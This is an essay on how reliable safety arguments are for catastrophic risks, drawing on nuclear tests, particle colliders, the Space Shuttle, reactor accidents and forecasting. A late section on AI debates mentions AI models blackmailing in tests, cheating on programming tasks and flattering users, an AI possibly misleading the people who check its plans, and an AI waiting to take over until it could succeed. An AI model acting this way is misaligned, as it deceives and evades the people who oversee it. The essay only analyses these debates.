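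Where they had no measurements, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react about as often as their size allowed. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, although the margin became worryingly small at around 100 billion degrees. To heat enough air to that temperature, a bomb would have to use up more than a thousand tonnes of nuclear material.

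Assuming the worst about a measurement guards against error in that measurement, but the calculation can still be wrong if its model is wrong. The three physicists seem to have understood this, because they concluded by acknowledging a remote possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. They also thought the argument was so complex, and its experimental basis so poor, that further work was highly desirable.

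Other physicists later did much of that work. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure the reactions, and the measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as seawater contains.

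Bethe was therefore right about the danger, but Teller conceded in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because physicists then had to extrapolate further from known facts. They relied on their safety argument before they had made the measurements that best supported it.

Wiescher and Langanke also point out that the 1946 report left out the reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. By the 1960s, weapons tests had doubled the proportion of this carbon in the atmosphere. The reaction couldn't set fire to the air, but the omission shows how easily experts can miss part of what a bomb does.

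### Castle Bravo

Eight years after that report, a reaction that the bomb's designers had neglected made the Castle Bravo explosion much larger than expected. The bomb used lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* reports that about 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which the designers were counting on to fuel the explosion. Nearly all the rest was lithium-7, which also supplied fuel when it broke up. According to Ord and colleagues, this neglected reaction contributed most of the energy, and the test produced 15 megatons instead of about 6.

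Ord and colleagues treat this as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the underlying theory but applied it too narrowly. The example suits their purposes because the designers were experts in a hard science, knew the stakes, and had every reason to get the yield right.

*Castle Bravo*, an official history by Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), cites a message sent eleven days before the test in which the designers gave an upper limit as high as the eventual yield. They did not expect so large an explosion but said that safety planning should allow for it. People often say that nobody had allowed for it. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on which Ord and colleagues relied, gives an estimated range of 4 to 8 megatons and treats 8 as the maximum. Kunkle worked for Los Alamos and Ristvet for a defence agency, so their employers had reputations to protect, but the two authors cite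 a specific document and are probably right about the limit.

The test's planners protected equipment against the most probable yield but people against the maximum possible one. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, told his staff to plan for a yield even larger than 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented immediate deaths. Ogle could protect people from the effects of the lithium-7 reaction without knowing about it, because he doubted the calculation and left enough room for it to be wrong.

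The planners had left a generous margin for the blast but too small a margin for fallout, and the extra distance did not protect people from it. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation, and a Japanese fisherman died. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the islands would have been contaminated even if the bomb had performed as designed, because the radioactive cloud would still have been enormous. A later 7-megaton test produced a cloud about 45 miles wide within ten minutes. On the day of Bravo, the winds at the important heights were only about 10 degrees off the forecast, which was within the normal error but in the wrong direction.

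### Cosmic rays and colliders

Particle colliders raise the same problem with much higher stakes. Critics of the Brookhaven collider (RHIC) worried mainly about strangelets, the hypothetical clumps of matter in Posner's calculation. They also worried that empty space might not be in its lowest energy state. If so, a violent enough collision might start a bubble of lower-energy "true vacuum" that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

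Physicists usually answer with the *cosmic-ray argument*. Fast particles from space have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with much more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions could destroy a planet or a star, astronomers should see the results. This argument is strong because it doesn't depend on a correct theory of strangelets.

The Moon's survival under cosmic rays doesn't by itself show that a collider is safe, because a strangelet made when a cosmic ray hits the Moon would be moving very fast and might pass straight through. In a collider, two particles meet head-on, so the debris can be slow enough to stay and do damage. Arnon Dar and colleagues therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strangelets from these collisions would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields and end up inside newly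 forming stars. A dangerous strangelet would make the star explode, so the team used astronomers' rough estimate of how often stars explode to calculate that the risk was below two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in this argument. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. Kent also found that different versions of the paper, which examined whether an experiment could destroy the Earth, stated the probabilities wrongly, though these may only have been typing mistakes.

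In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that, because of the anthropic shadow, the Earth's survival might not show that such disasters are rare. They used the Earth's age instead. If true vacuum swallowed any given region of space about once every billion years, a region would have only about a 2% chance of lasting an extra four billion years. Most people would then live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such disasters are much rarer than that. They concluded that the risk from colliders was less than one in a trillion a year.

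Ord and colleagues called the gap a demonstrated flaw in an important safety argument and noted that RHIC had been running for five years before anyone fixed the flaw. If Thomas is right that people can count their own survival as evidence, the original argument needed less repair than Ord and colleagues thought. But physicists had not considered whether survival counts as evidence, and a reader in 2000 couldn't have known that the answer would be reassuring.

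### Black holes and arguments in series

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, which began operating in 2008, raised a third worry, that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson 2017) describes how the reassurances changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the new collider might make one if space has extra dimensions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any black holes would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned it, and CERN commissioned more work.

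The resulting study, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, made three arguments so that each could take over if the one before it failed:

1. Several different theories imply that small black holes evaporate almost at once.
2. If they don't evaporate, they probably keep any electric charge they have. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth, so the Earth's survival suggests that they are harmless.
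3. If they neither evaporate nor stay charged, they either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars. White dwarfs and neutron stars can stop even fast, neutral black holes, and astronomers can see that these stars last far longer than they would if the black holes were dangerous.

Ord and colleagues thought the three arguments together were much stronger than any one alone. If each had a 1-in-100 chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance that all three fail would be one in a million. But the arguments may share assumptions about gravity, or about what astronomers are seeing. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake that would ruin all three, the chance that they all fail is at least one in a thousand. Engineers had the same difficulty with separately written versions of a program.

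Several reviews can also miss the same error, and they may be little better than one if the reviewers all rely on the same drawing. In 2007 a magnet unit for the collider burst during a test because its designers had missed a simple balance of forces. Johnson quotes the director of the American laboratory that built it, who was "dumbfounded" that four engineering reviews had missed it as well.

A very small number can also make an argument look stronger than it is. In a talk, Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. According to Johnson, he meant the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived if the laws of physics allowed the collider to make dangerous black holes. The star's survival is excellent evidence of safety if the model of the star is right. But if there is even a one-in-a-million chance that the model is seriously wrong, it makes no practical difference whether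 the figure is 10⁻⁴⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

### Doubt in both directions

When a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, doubt about its argument raises the estimated risk, because almost any other estimate is higher. Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, in general, such doubt could just as easily lower the estimate as raise it, which was also true of Taleb's argument about distrusting models.

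This gives the direction of the correction but not its size, which depends heavily on P(X given not A). A flaw in a safety argument doesn't create a danger. Whether or not the argument is sound, a strangelet could destroy the Earth only if strange matter is more stable than ordinary matter, the collider makes some with the right charge, and it reacts with ordinary matter often enough to grow. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction even gave a smaller upper limit on the risk than the argument it repaired. But at Bravo, the reaction missing from the calculation was real and more than doubled the size of the explosion.

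A second objection is that any argument can be doubted endlessly. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so the method might seem to forbid everything. Ord and colleagues reply that if nobody can describe a plausible way for dropping the pencil to cause a disaster, holding on to it seems just as likely to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel, much as they do in Hansson's test for imagined harms. A collider is different because physicists can describe how running it might cause a disaster, but not how leaving it off might.

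The authors also applied their reasoning to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should simply accept a report's figure of one in a billion. There is still a 10% chance that one in a million is the better estimate, so the average is

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

or about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

People who use this method can still trust some very small probabilities. They can calculate the chance of winning a lottery accurately even when it is well below one in a million, because they understand how the draw works and have watched many draws. If a model predicts small disasters as well as large ones, Ord and colleagues suggest checking it in the same way, by comparing its predictions with the small disasters that have happened. They also recommend having other people repeat the calculations, looking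 for independent arguments, and setting up one team to assess the risk and another to argue that the danger is real.

### When the remaining doubt is small enough

People can stop worrying about possible flaws in a safety argument when the chance of a serious flaw, multiplied by the chance of disaster given that flaw, is small compared with the stakes. Ord and colleagues applied this test to the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the product would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given that flaw would have to be below 0.15%.

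They thought it would be overly bold to assume such a low figure without a substantial argument. Yet their opening example used 0.1%, which would pass. That figure gives 650 expected deaths, and 1% gives 6,500. The case against the collider is therefore weaker than the formula makes it look, because it depends on a number that almost nobody knows how to estimate. It also leaves out the benefits of the research. No existing safety argument would meet Kent's far stricter bound.

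The case for more checking is much stronger. Suppose an argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance if it is. The expected loss is 6,500 lives. An independent review that reduced the chance of an undetected flaw to 1 in 10,000 would save 5,850 lives on average, which would easily justify delaying an experiment for a year. A second review that cut the chance by another factor of ten would save 585, and a third would save about 59. At some point another review is no longer worthwhile, or the reviewers stop finding mistakes because they all think alike. People should then either accept the remaining risk or change the experiment, since further calculation won't help much.

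### What a judge can assess

Someone outside physics may have to decide whether a safety calculation has been checked well enough. In 1997 opponents of Cassini, a space probe carrying 32.8 kilograms of plutonium, asked an American court to stop its launch. The judge refused, relying on estimates of the costs and probabilities. Johnson thinks this approach fails for experiments at the edge of physics, because possible errors in the estimates are much larger than the estimates themselves.

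He also doubts that a judge could find disinterested experts. CERN has claimed that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research, and all five members of the group that assessed the collider's safety worked in CERN's theory division. One of them, John Ellis, later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion". He was explaining that the cosmic-ray argument resolves every new worry. The remark may show only that he found the argument convincing, but people who are sure of the answer are less likely to look hard for a mistake.

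CERN also stated its conclusion more confidently without finding new evidence. Giddings and Mangano had written that there was no risk "of any significance". The safety group changed this to no conceivable danger, and a CERN policy committee then called the group's report proof that the collider was safe. CERN's chief scientist said that officials had instructions to describe the probability as zero, because the public would misunderstand "very small". His worry was reasonable, but the instruction hid the question a judge would most need to ask, which is how the physicists knew.

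Johnson proposes that judges examine the circumstances in which scientists made their argument, including whether the scientists' careers depend on the answer, how the organisation treats dissent, and whether the argument is simple enough to leave little room for bias. Judges could also compare what scientists say in defence of an experiment with what they say about the same physics elsewhere. For example, a physicist who tells the court that Hawking radiation is certain should not have told a funding agency that the collider is needed to find out whether it exists.

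These are sensible ways to estimate the chance that an argument is flawed, and a judge doesn't need to understand black holes to use them. They are much less useful for judging whether a flaw would mean disaster. Scientists with a stake in an experiment can be right about its safety, as Bethe was about the atmosphere. A judge who stopped every experiment with interested experts and a complicated safety argument would stop a lot of harmless research. A better first step would usually be to order an independent review, with access to the calculations and enough time to challenge them, before anyone turns the machine on.

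## How well past failures were predicted

Reviewers can find mistakes in a single safety calculation, but judging how well people foresee disasters in general requires comparing many predictions with what happened. Some of the best records come from spaceflight and nuclear power, where people estimated the risks numerically.

### The odds of losing a shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Everyone aboard died on two of those flights, when Challenger broke apart during launch in 1986 and Columbia broke apart during reentry in 2003.

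The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates of the risk, and managers gave the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

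The space shuttle program lost two shuttles in 135 flights, which is strong evidence against the managers' estimate of the risk. The chance of two or more losses was about one in a million under their estimate and 39% under the engineers'. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* gives NASA's estimate before Challenger as 1 in 10,000, but even at that rate the chance of two or more losses was only about 1 in 11,000.

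The record doesn't show that 1 in 100 was exactly right. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) lists other predictions, including Weatherwax's 1 in 35. That figure also fits the record fairly well, since it gives a 26% chance of two or fewer losses.

Counting the failures of similar machines was one way to get a realistic figure. NASA's range safety officer found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials rejected the comparison, arguing that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman wondered whether they meant it was close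 to 1 or ought to be.

The most pessimistic estimate wasn't always the most accurate. NASA's managers put the chance of a shuttle main engine failure at 1 in 100,000, engineers at its Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. No main engine ever destroyed a shuttle. If the consultant meant the chance of losing the vehicle, his estimate implies only a 7% to 26% chance of that record, so he was probably too pessimistic. Feynman reported these estimates after the Challenger accident, when engineers had good reason to remember their doubts.

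### Risks missing from the list

NASA later estimated how dangerous the early shuttle flights had been. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) applied the agency's latest risk model, which drew on 30 years of experience, to the shuttle as it was at each stage. Benjamin and colleagues report the resulting risk for the first flight as 1 in 12. A press report copied on the forum collectSPACE gives somewhat higher figures from a NASA study, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16.

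These estimates may be too high. At the odds in the press report, the shuttle had about a 7% chance of getting through the 24 flights before the Challenger accident. Either NASA was lucky, or analysts overestimated the risk because they already knew about both accidents.

Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, because nobody dealt with its main causes. It fell significantly only after the accidents had exposed them. In the late 1990s, NASA followed a federal directive to stop using Freon when it applied foam to the fuel tank. More debris then struck the shuttle, and according to Benjamin and colleagues, the total risk rose by about 80%.

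Benjamin and colleagues also estimated the risk a careful analyst could have calculated before Challenger. They took the later model and removed what was learned from the two accidents. The resulting estimate was about a fifth of the real risk just before Challenger. If the real risk was 1 in 10, the analyst would have calculated about 1 in 50, which is still 2,000 times the managers' figure.

The analyst would have missed so much because *probabilistic risk assessment* works badly when parts affect each other in ways that nobody designed. Analysts using this method list the sequences of events that could lead to disaster, estimate the probability of each and add up the probabilities. They can account for several parts failing in combination if they understand how the parts depend on one another. But hot gas leaking from Challenger's booster struck the fuel tank, and foam falling from Columbia's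 tank broke the edge of its wing. Tests of each part alone tend not to reveal such interactions.

Benjamin and colleagues made similar comparisons for other technologies. The table shows roughly how many times larger the total risk was than the risk people knew about.

| Technology | Total risk divided by known risk |
|---|---|
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets, early flights | 10 |
| Atlas rocket, early flights | 3 |
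| Delta rocket, early flights | 1 |
| Shuttle, just before Challenger | 5 |
| Hydro-mechanical devices, when new | 6 |
| US Army systems, when new | 3 |

Delta did well because its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed in 5 of its 10 launches in its first year. For the rockets and the shuttle, the chance of a loss typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed each fault as it appeared. This is good evidence that engineers learned by trial and error, but they lost vehicles in the process.

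These ratios also suggest how much to raise a calculated risk to allow for what the calculation leaves out, a question Ord and colleagues left open. Multiplying by three to ten seems reasonable for a new machine of a fairly ordinary kind. But nearly all the figures come from machines that failed often enough for people to count the failures, so they don't show that multiplying by ten would be enough for a calculated risk of one in a billion.

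### The Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first full modern risk assessment of this kind. It predicted that an American power reactor would suffer a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, about once in 20,000 years of operation.

By 2014 the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, with core melts at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Benjamin and colleagues counted these as three accidents, which gave a rate of one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives one per 3,000 reactor-years, nearly seven times the predicted rate.

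Chance could explain some of the gap. If the prediction was right, the expected number of accidents by then was 0.75, and the chance of three or more was about 4%. The study was also about American plants, and only one of the three accidents happened in the United States. Benjamin and colleagues suggest a ratio as high as ten, because two of the accidents came within the first 4,000 reactor-years. This seems less convincing, since choosing the worst stretch of a short record makes almost any prediction look bad.

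Of the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a known risk. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked instruments that would have shown the operators what was wrong, a possibility the study had not considered. At Chernobyl, the operators took actions that risk analysts of the time did not model. On this classification, the analysts estimated the rate of accidents from known risks roughly correctly but missed the scenarios behind two of the three accidents.

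Even so, an estimate wrong by a factor of four to seven is very useful. The analysts made it before any large power reactor had melted down, and a government could have used it to decide how many reactors to build and where.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

Sometimes people find the exact failure mode in advance. Challenger's solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints to keep in the burning gas. Early tests had shown that the joint was faulty, and NASA's own engineers had judged the design unacceptable. *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, describes how managers at NASA and at Thiokol, which made the boosters, first failed to recognise the fault, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a risk of flying.

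The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident records that from December 1982 NASA classed the shuttle's booster seals as "Criticality 1", meaning that they had no backup and that their failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, engineers found a joint in which the first seal had failed and gas had eroded the second. In response, NASA imposed a formal launch constraint.

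That month Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote to the company's vice president for engineering about the erosion, in a memo that the Online Ethics Center reproduces. Price (2023) quotes its prediction of "a catastrophe of the highest order" in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Boisjoly and four colleagues argued for hours that the cold made launching too dangerous. Thiokol's managers agreed at first and recommended a delay, but they overruled their engineers after NASA officials objected.

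Feynman rejected the managers' argument that the seals had a safety factor of three. They based that figure on an earlier flight, where gas had eroded a seal a third of its radius deep, and on an experiment in which a seal failed only when it was cut a full radius deep. Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The designers did not intend the beam to crack at all, so the crack shows that they don't understand the bridge. The erosion of the seals also varied between flights, and nobody knew why.

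Soviet engineers had a similar warning about the RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl. To shut it down, operators lowered control rods that absorb neutrons. A length of graphite hung below each absorber, with water beneath the graphite when the rod was fully raised. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out this water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction at the bottom of the core could speed up for a few seconds. Under some conditions, pressing the emergency button would therefore increase the reactor's power.

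INSAG-7, a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives the history of this flaw. Engineers measured the effect in late 1983 while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's Unit 4, which exploded in April 1986. The chief design engineer told the other plants about it and said he would change the design, but he didn't. People widely believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur, but on the night of the accident they occurred in almost every detail.

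An accident in 1975 at a reactor of the same type, near Leningrad, had also offered a chance to foresee the Chernobyl disaster. It released radioactivity, and a government commission blamed the design and recommended work on the shutdown system, including the development of a faster one. But the official explanation was a manufacturing defect, and nobody told the people in charge of the other plants what had really happened.

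Even a correct prediction can lead to the wrong precaution. Acting on the 1983 warning might not have been enough. The chief design engineer had recommended limiting how many rods operators could raise fully, but the Soviet commission that reviewed the accident found that his limit would still have allowed dangerous rod positions. Other proposals, such as redesigning the rods to remove the water, might have prevented the accident.

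Foresight prevents a failure only if somebody predicts it, the right people believe the prediction, and they choose a precaution that works. In the earlier test of whether a search is worth doing, *q* is the probability that all of this happens. Suppose analysts find 80% of the fatal flaws, managers act on a quarter of those findings, and half of their precautions work. Then *q* is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 10%. Finding every flaw would raise *q* only to 12.5%, while acting on every finding would raise it to 40%.

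### Two biases in the record

After an accident, investigators search the files for anyone who predicted it, but nobody searches as hard for warnings about parts that never failed. Famous cases can therefore make warnings seem more reliable than they were. People know about the engineers' warnings before Challenger and Chernobyl, and the French war games that showed the danger in the Ardennes, because the disasters happened. The shuttle had hundreds of other parts with the same Criticality 1 rating as the seals, so managers could not tell from the rating alone which part would kill the crew.

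Successful precautions create a bias in the other direction, because a prevented disaster usually looks just like a false alarm. William Ogle's safety margin at Castle Bravo is an exception, because the test went ahead and the explosion was as large as he had allowed for. If NASA had delayed the January 1986 launch until a warm day and then redesigned the seals, some people would probably still think Boisjoly had been overcautious.

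Both biases can arise from the same warnings. Suppose engineers give 200 serious warnings, of which four are correct, and managers ignore half of the correct warnings and half of the mistaken ones.

- Of the 100 warnings they ignore, two lead to disasters. Investigators find that engineers predicted both, so the engineers look infallible.
- Of the 100 warnings they act on, two prevent disasters and 98 were unnecessary. Nothing happens in any of these cases, so the engineers look like alarmists.

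In each group, 2% of the warnings were right. If every precaution would work, acting on all 200 warnings is worthwhile when the average precaution costs less than a fiftieth as much as a disaster.

To measure foresight fairly, researchers would have to collect warnings before anyone knew the outcomes, including the warnings that people acted on. They would also need to tell which of the prevented failures would otherwise have happened. An engineer can sometimes find out by replacing a part and testing the old one to destruction, but nobody can run such a test for a failure that would destroy everything.

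Investigators can also misjudge the cause of an accident. In 1986 the IAEA's advisers put most of the blame for Chernobyl on its operators, partly because of what Soviet experts had told them. In 1992, with more information, IAEA advisers shifted the emphasis to the design of the control rods and safety systems. Anyone who used the first report to judge predictions made before the accident would have given too little credit to the engineers who had found the flaw in the rods.

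### Counting false alarms

For a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to count how often regulators had made the opposite mistake of acting against a danger that wasn't real. They collected 88 cases in which critics claimed this had happened, but agreed with the critics on only four: the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, the restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, the restrictions on irradiated food, and the response to southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. In most of the other cases, they thought that the danger was real, that scientists had not settled the question, or that regulators had never acted on the alarm.

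This is good evidence that critics of precaution exaggerated many of their examples. It doesn't show that only 4 in 88 precautions are mistaken, because the 88 cases were precautions that critics had challenged, not a sample of everything regulators did. Most precautions are never challenged, and some of those may have been needless too.

The result also depends on how strictly researchers define a false alarm. If they call a warning false only after science has shown there was no danger, most unnecessary precautions will stay in the undecided group, because proving something harmless is very hard. Fears about recombinant DNA, for example, would probably stay there.

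Acting on a false alarm can still be reasonable. In 1976 officials found a new strain of flu and, remembering the 1918 pandemic, vaccinated about 45 million people. Several hundred of them developed a serious nerve disorder, and the epidemic did not come. Whether the officials were wrong depends on how likely a pandemic seemed at the time and how many lives a vaccine would have saved, as well as on what happened.

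### How many hazards a team finds

Engineers often search for failures with *failure mode and effects analysis*, in which a team goes through a system step by step and lists how each part could fail and what would follow. One way to test the method is to see whether two teams produce the same list. In 2009 Nada Shebl, Bryony Dean Franklin and Nick Barber reported a study in which two teams separately analysed the use of two antibiotics in British hospitals. Fewer than a fifth of the failures the teams found were on both lists.

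A low overlap between two teams' hazard lists suggests that both teams missed many hazards. Suppose each team lists 50 hazards and 15 are on both lists. The first team found 15 of the second team's 50, or 30%. If the first team was equally likely to find any hazard, its own 50 are about 30% of the total, so there are about 167 hazards. The two teams found 85 different ones, which leaves about half undiscovered.

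The true total is probably higher, because some hazards are much easier to notice than others. Both teams will find the obvious ones, which raises the overlap and makes the lists look more complete than they are. Every team might miss hidden interactions like those that destroyed the two shuttles.

These results are a good reason to use several teams with different backgrounds, but they don't show that the searches are useless. A hospital that fixes half of its hazards will be safer, provided the fixes don't create as many new ones. Fixing half is much less reassuring when a single missed hazard would do irreversible damage.

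### Experts and superforecasters

For risks with no engineering model, people mostly have to rely on forecasters. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 80 experts, most of them on particular dangers, and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary political and economic events. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The gap was proportionally wider for AI, though Narayanan and Kapoor criticised those estimates.

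The participants spent months exchanging arguments, and the organisers rewarded them for being persuasive, but the two groups' views hardly moved closer together. This suggests that the disagreement was not mainly due to arguments one side hadn't heard.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later checked the predictions that had come due by 2025. It found no clear difference in overall accuracy between experts and superforecasters. Both had underestimated progress in AI. For example, an AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had put the chance of this happening by then at 8.6%, and the superforecasters had put it at 2.3%.

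That result favours the experts, but it is weak evidence about extinction. Somebody could be right about how quickly AI learns mathematics and wrong about whether it will be dangerous. The institute also found that people who made better short-run forecasts did not hold noticeably different views about the long-run risks. So short-run accuracy, which is all people can check, doesn't yet help much in deciding which group to believe.

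### Predictions about AI

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether an AI would reach the gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. An AI did reach it, which supports Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by about two to one, although neither of them expected it.

Yudkowsky's best-known predictions are much harder to score. In June 2022 he published a list of 43 "lethalities", his reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. Most are about systems powerful enough to do that, so no one can tell yet whether they are true. A few have implications for ordinary systems, and in the spring of 2026 one reader went through the list to check these.

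Yudkowsky had argued that an AI trained to solve the problems people want solved will readily become able to solve problems they don't want it to be able to solve. One reader thought this had proved wrong, because companies were spending billions of dollars on training for particular fields and their models improved much faster in those fields than in others. Others objected that those fields included programming and AI research, which they considered among the most dangerous skills an AI could have. They also pointed out that each new generation of models had improved at many things at once.

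Yudkowsky had also written that an AI whose plans people can fully understand beforehand must be much weaker than people in that field. The reader answered that AI systems were already better than he was at finding security flaws in software, and that he could still follow everything they did. A defender replied that people might need months or years to check a very complicated design, and that an AI might be trying to mislead them. Yudkowsky's statement looks too strong as a general claim, since an AI can be faster and more thorough than a person and still be comprehensible. It could still be true of the plans he was most worried about.

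The reader concluded that Christiano's reply to the list had held up better. Christiano had expected AI to learn from large numbers of short tasks, and to speed up research by working closely with people before it could do the research alone. His record also has misses, including the Olympiad. He had also long expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year, but by 2026 he thought this only 40% likely, according to someone who had spoken to him.

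Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI, made a more general complaint about Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. In an essay, it asked for a theory that makes predictions about AI systems that precede superintelligence. It agreed that demanding evidence from a superintelligent AI would be unreasonable, but argued that a theory is in practice unfalsifiable if it can be tested only on the AI that kills everyone. S.K., a commenter on the forum LessWrong, reproduced the essay and answered it point by point.

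S.K. replied that no existing AI could survive without people, so one that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying now. Yudkowsky's list also says that many of the problems will not appear naturally at safe levels of ability. On this view, good behaviour by today's AI is hardly evidence against Yudkowsky's theory. Suppose his theory gives a 90% chance that AI will behave well at this stage, and a more hopeful theory gives 99%. Someone who thought the two equally likely should lower the probability of Yudkowsky's theory from 50% to about 48% after seeing good behaviour. The theory is therefore falsifiable in principle, but evidence against it builds up very slowly.

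Yudkowsky and Soares listed six kinds of bad AI behaviour, including blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery, as signs that AI has "alien drives". Mechanize replied that these are all familiar human faults and fit a theory of human drives better. S.K. pointed to a less human example, the fascination with spirals that several chatbots developed. Neither side had said beforehand which faults would count as alien, so the examples are weak support for either theory. They are better evidence for the more modest claim that developers don't always get the behaviour they want.

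Yudkowsky has sometimes made forecasts that other people can score. In September 2022 he asked on Manifold, a prediction market, whether researchers would be able by the end of 2026 to see inside a language model any useful pattern whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to scientists in 2006. He traded the probability down to 25%, apparently expecting the answer to be no. A no would be ambiguous, because it could mean that researchers had failed to understand the models or that the models contained nothing unfamiliar.

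## Whether survivable tests predict the dangerous case

Tests in safer conditions can provide some evidence about a failure nobody would survive, if their results carry over to the dangerous conditions. *Transfer* is the degree to which results carry over. Engineers assume some transfer whenever they test a part on a bench and then rely on it elsewhere. The loss of NASA's Mars Observer probe shows how that assumption can fail, and investigators had enough evidence to work out roughly why it did.

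### Eleven months in the cold

In August 1993, three days before Mars Observer was due to enter orbit around Mars, it began pressurising its fuel tanks, using small explosive charges to open the valves. JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* explains that the probe first turned off its transmitter to protect the tubes inside from the shock, and nobody heard from it after that.

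The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) had no wreckage and no data from the minutes when the probe failed. It listed 59 ways the probe could have failed and ruled out those that didn't fit the sudden and lasting loss of contact. It could not prove which of the remaining causes was responsible, but judged a burst pipe the most probable.

The probe's main engines mixed a fuel with an oxidiser, two liquids that ignite on contact. A single helium tank pressurised both, and one-way valves kept them apart. The board thought that a little oxidiser had seeped back through these valves during the eleven-month flight and condensed in the cold pipes. The inrushing helium would have driven this oxidiser into the fuel line, where the two liquids would have burned and burst the pipe. The escaping helium would then have set the probe spinning.

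Before launch, engineers had tested the tanks under pressure and checked the pressure regulator for leaks. They accepted the one-way valves through "qualification by similarity", because valves of the same kind had worked on Earth-orbiting satellites. But those satellites had warm pipes that were regularly purged, so a slow leak did little harm. Nobody tested the whole pressurisation system after assembly.

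The valves were originally supposed to hold for only five days, because the plan was to pressurise the tanks soon after launch. The American Institute of Physics reports that managers decided in February 1992 to wait until the probe was near Mars. On the Viking missions, small amounts of leaked propellant had reacted to form salts, which could jam the regulator open and overfill the tanks. Waiting was meant to prevent this, but it gave a different leak eleven months to build up.

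Engineers could have tested for the leak on the ground, even though no laboratory on Earth can reproduce months of weightlessness. After the loss, JPL tested identical valves on the ground for less than two weeks. Extrapolated to eleven months, the results suggested that one or two grams of oxidiser could have passed through valves that were working normally. The board calculated that a few tenths of a gram were enough to endanger the probe. Even a full eleven-month test would have ended about seven months before the probe reached Mars if it had begun when managers changed the plan.

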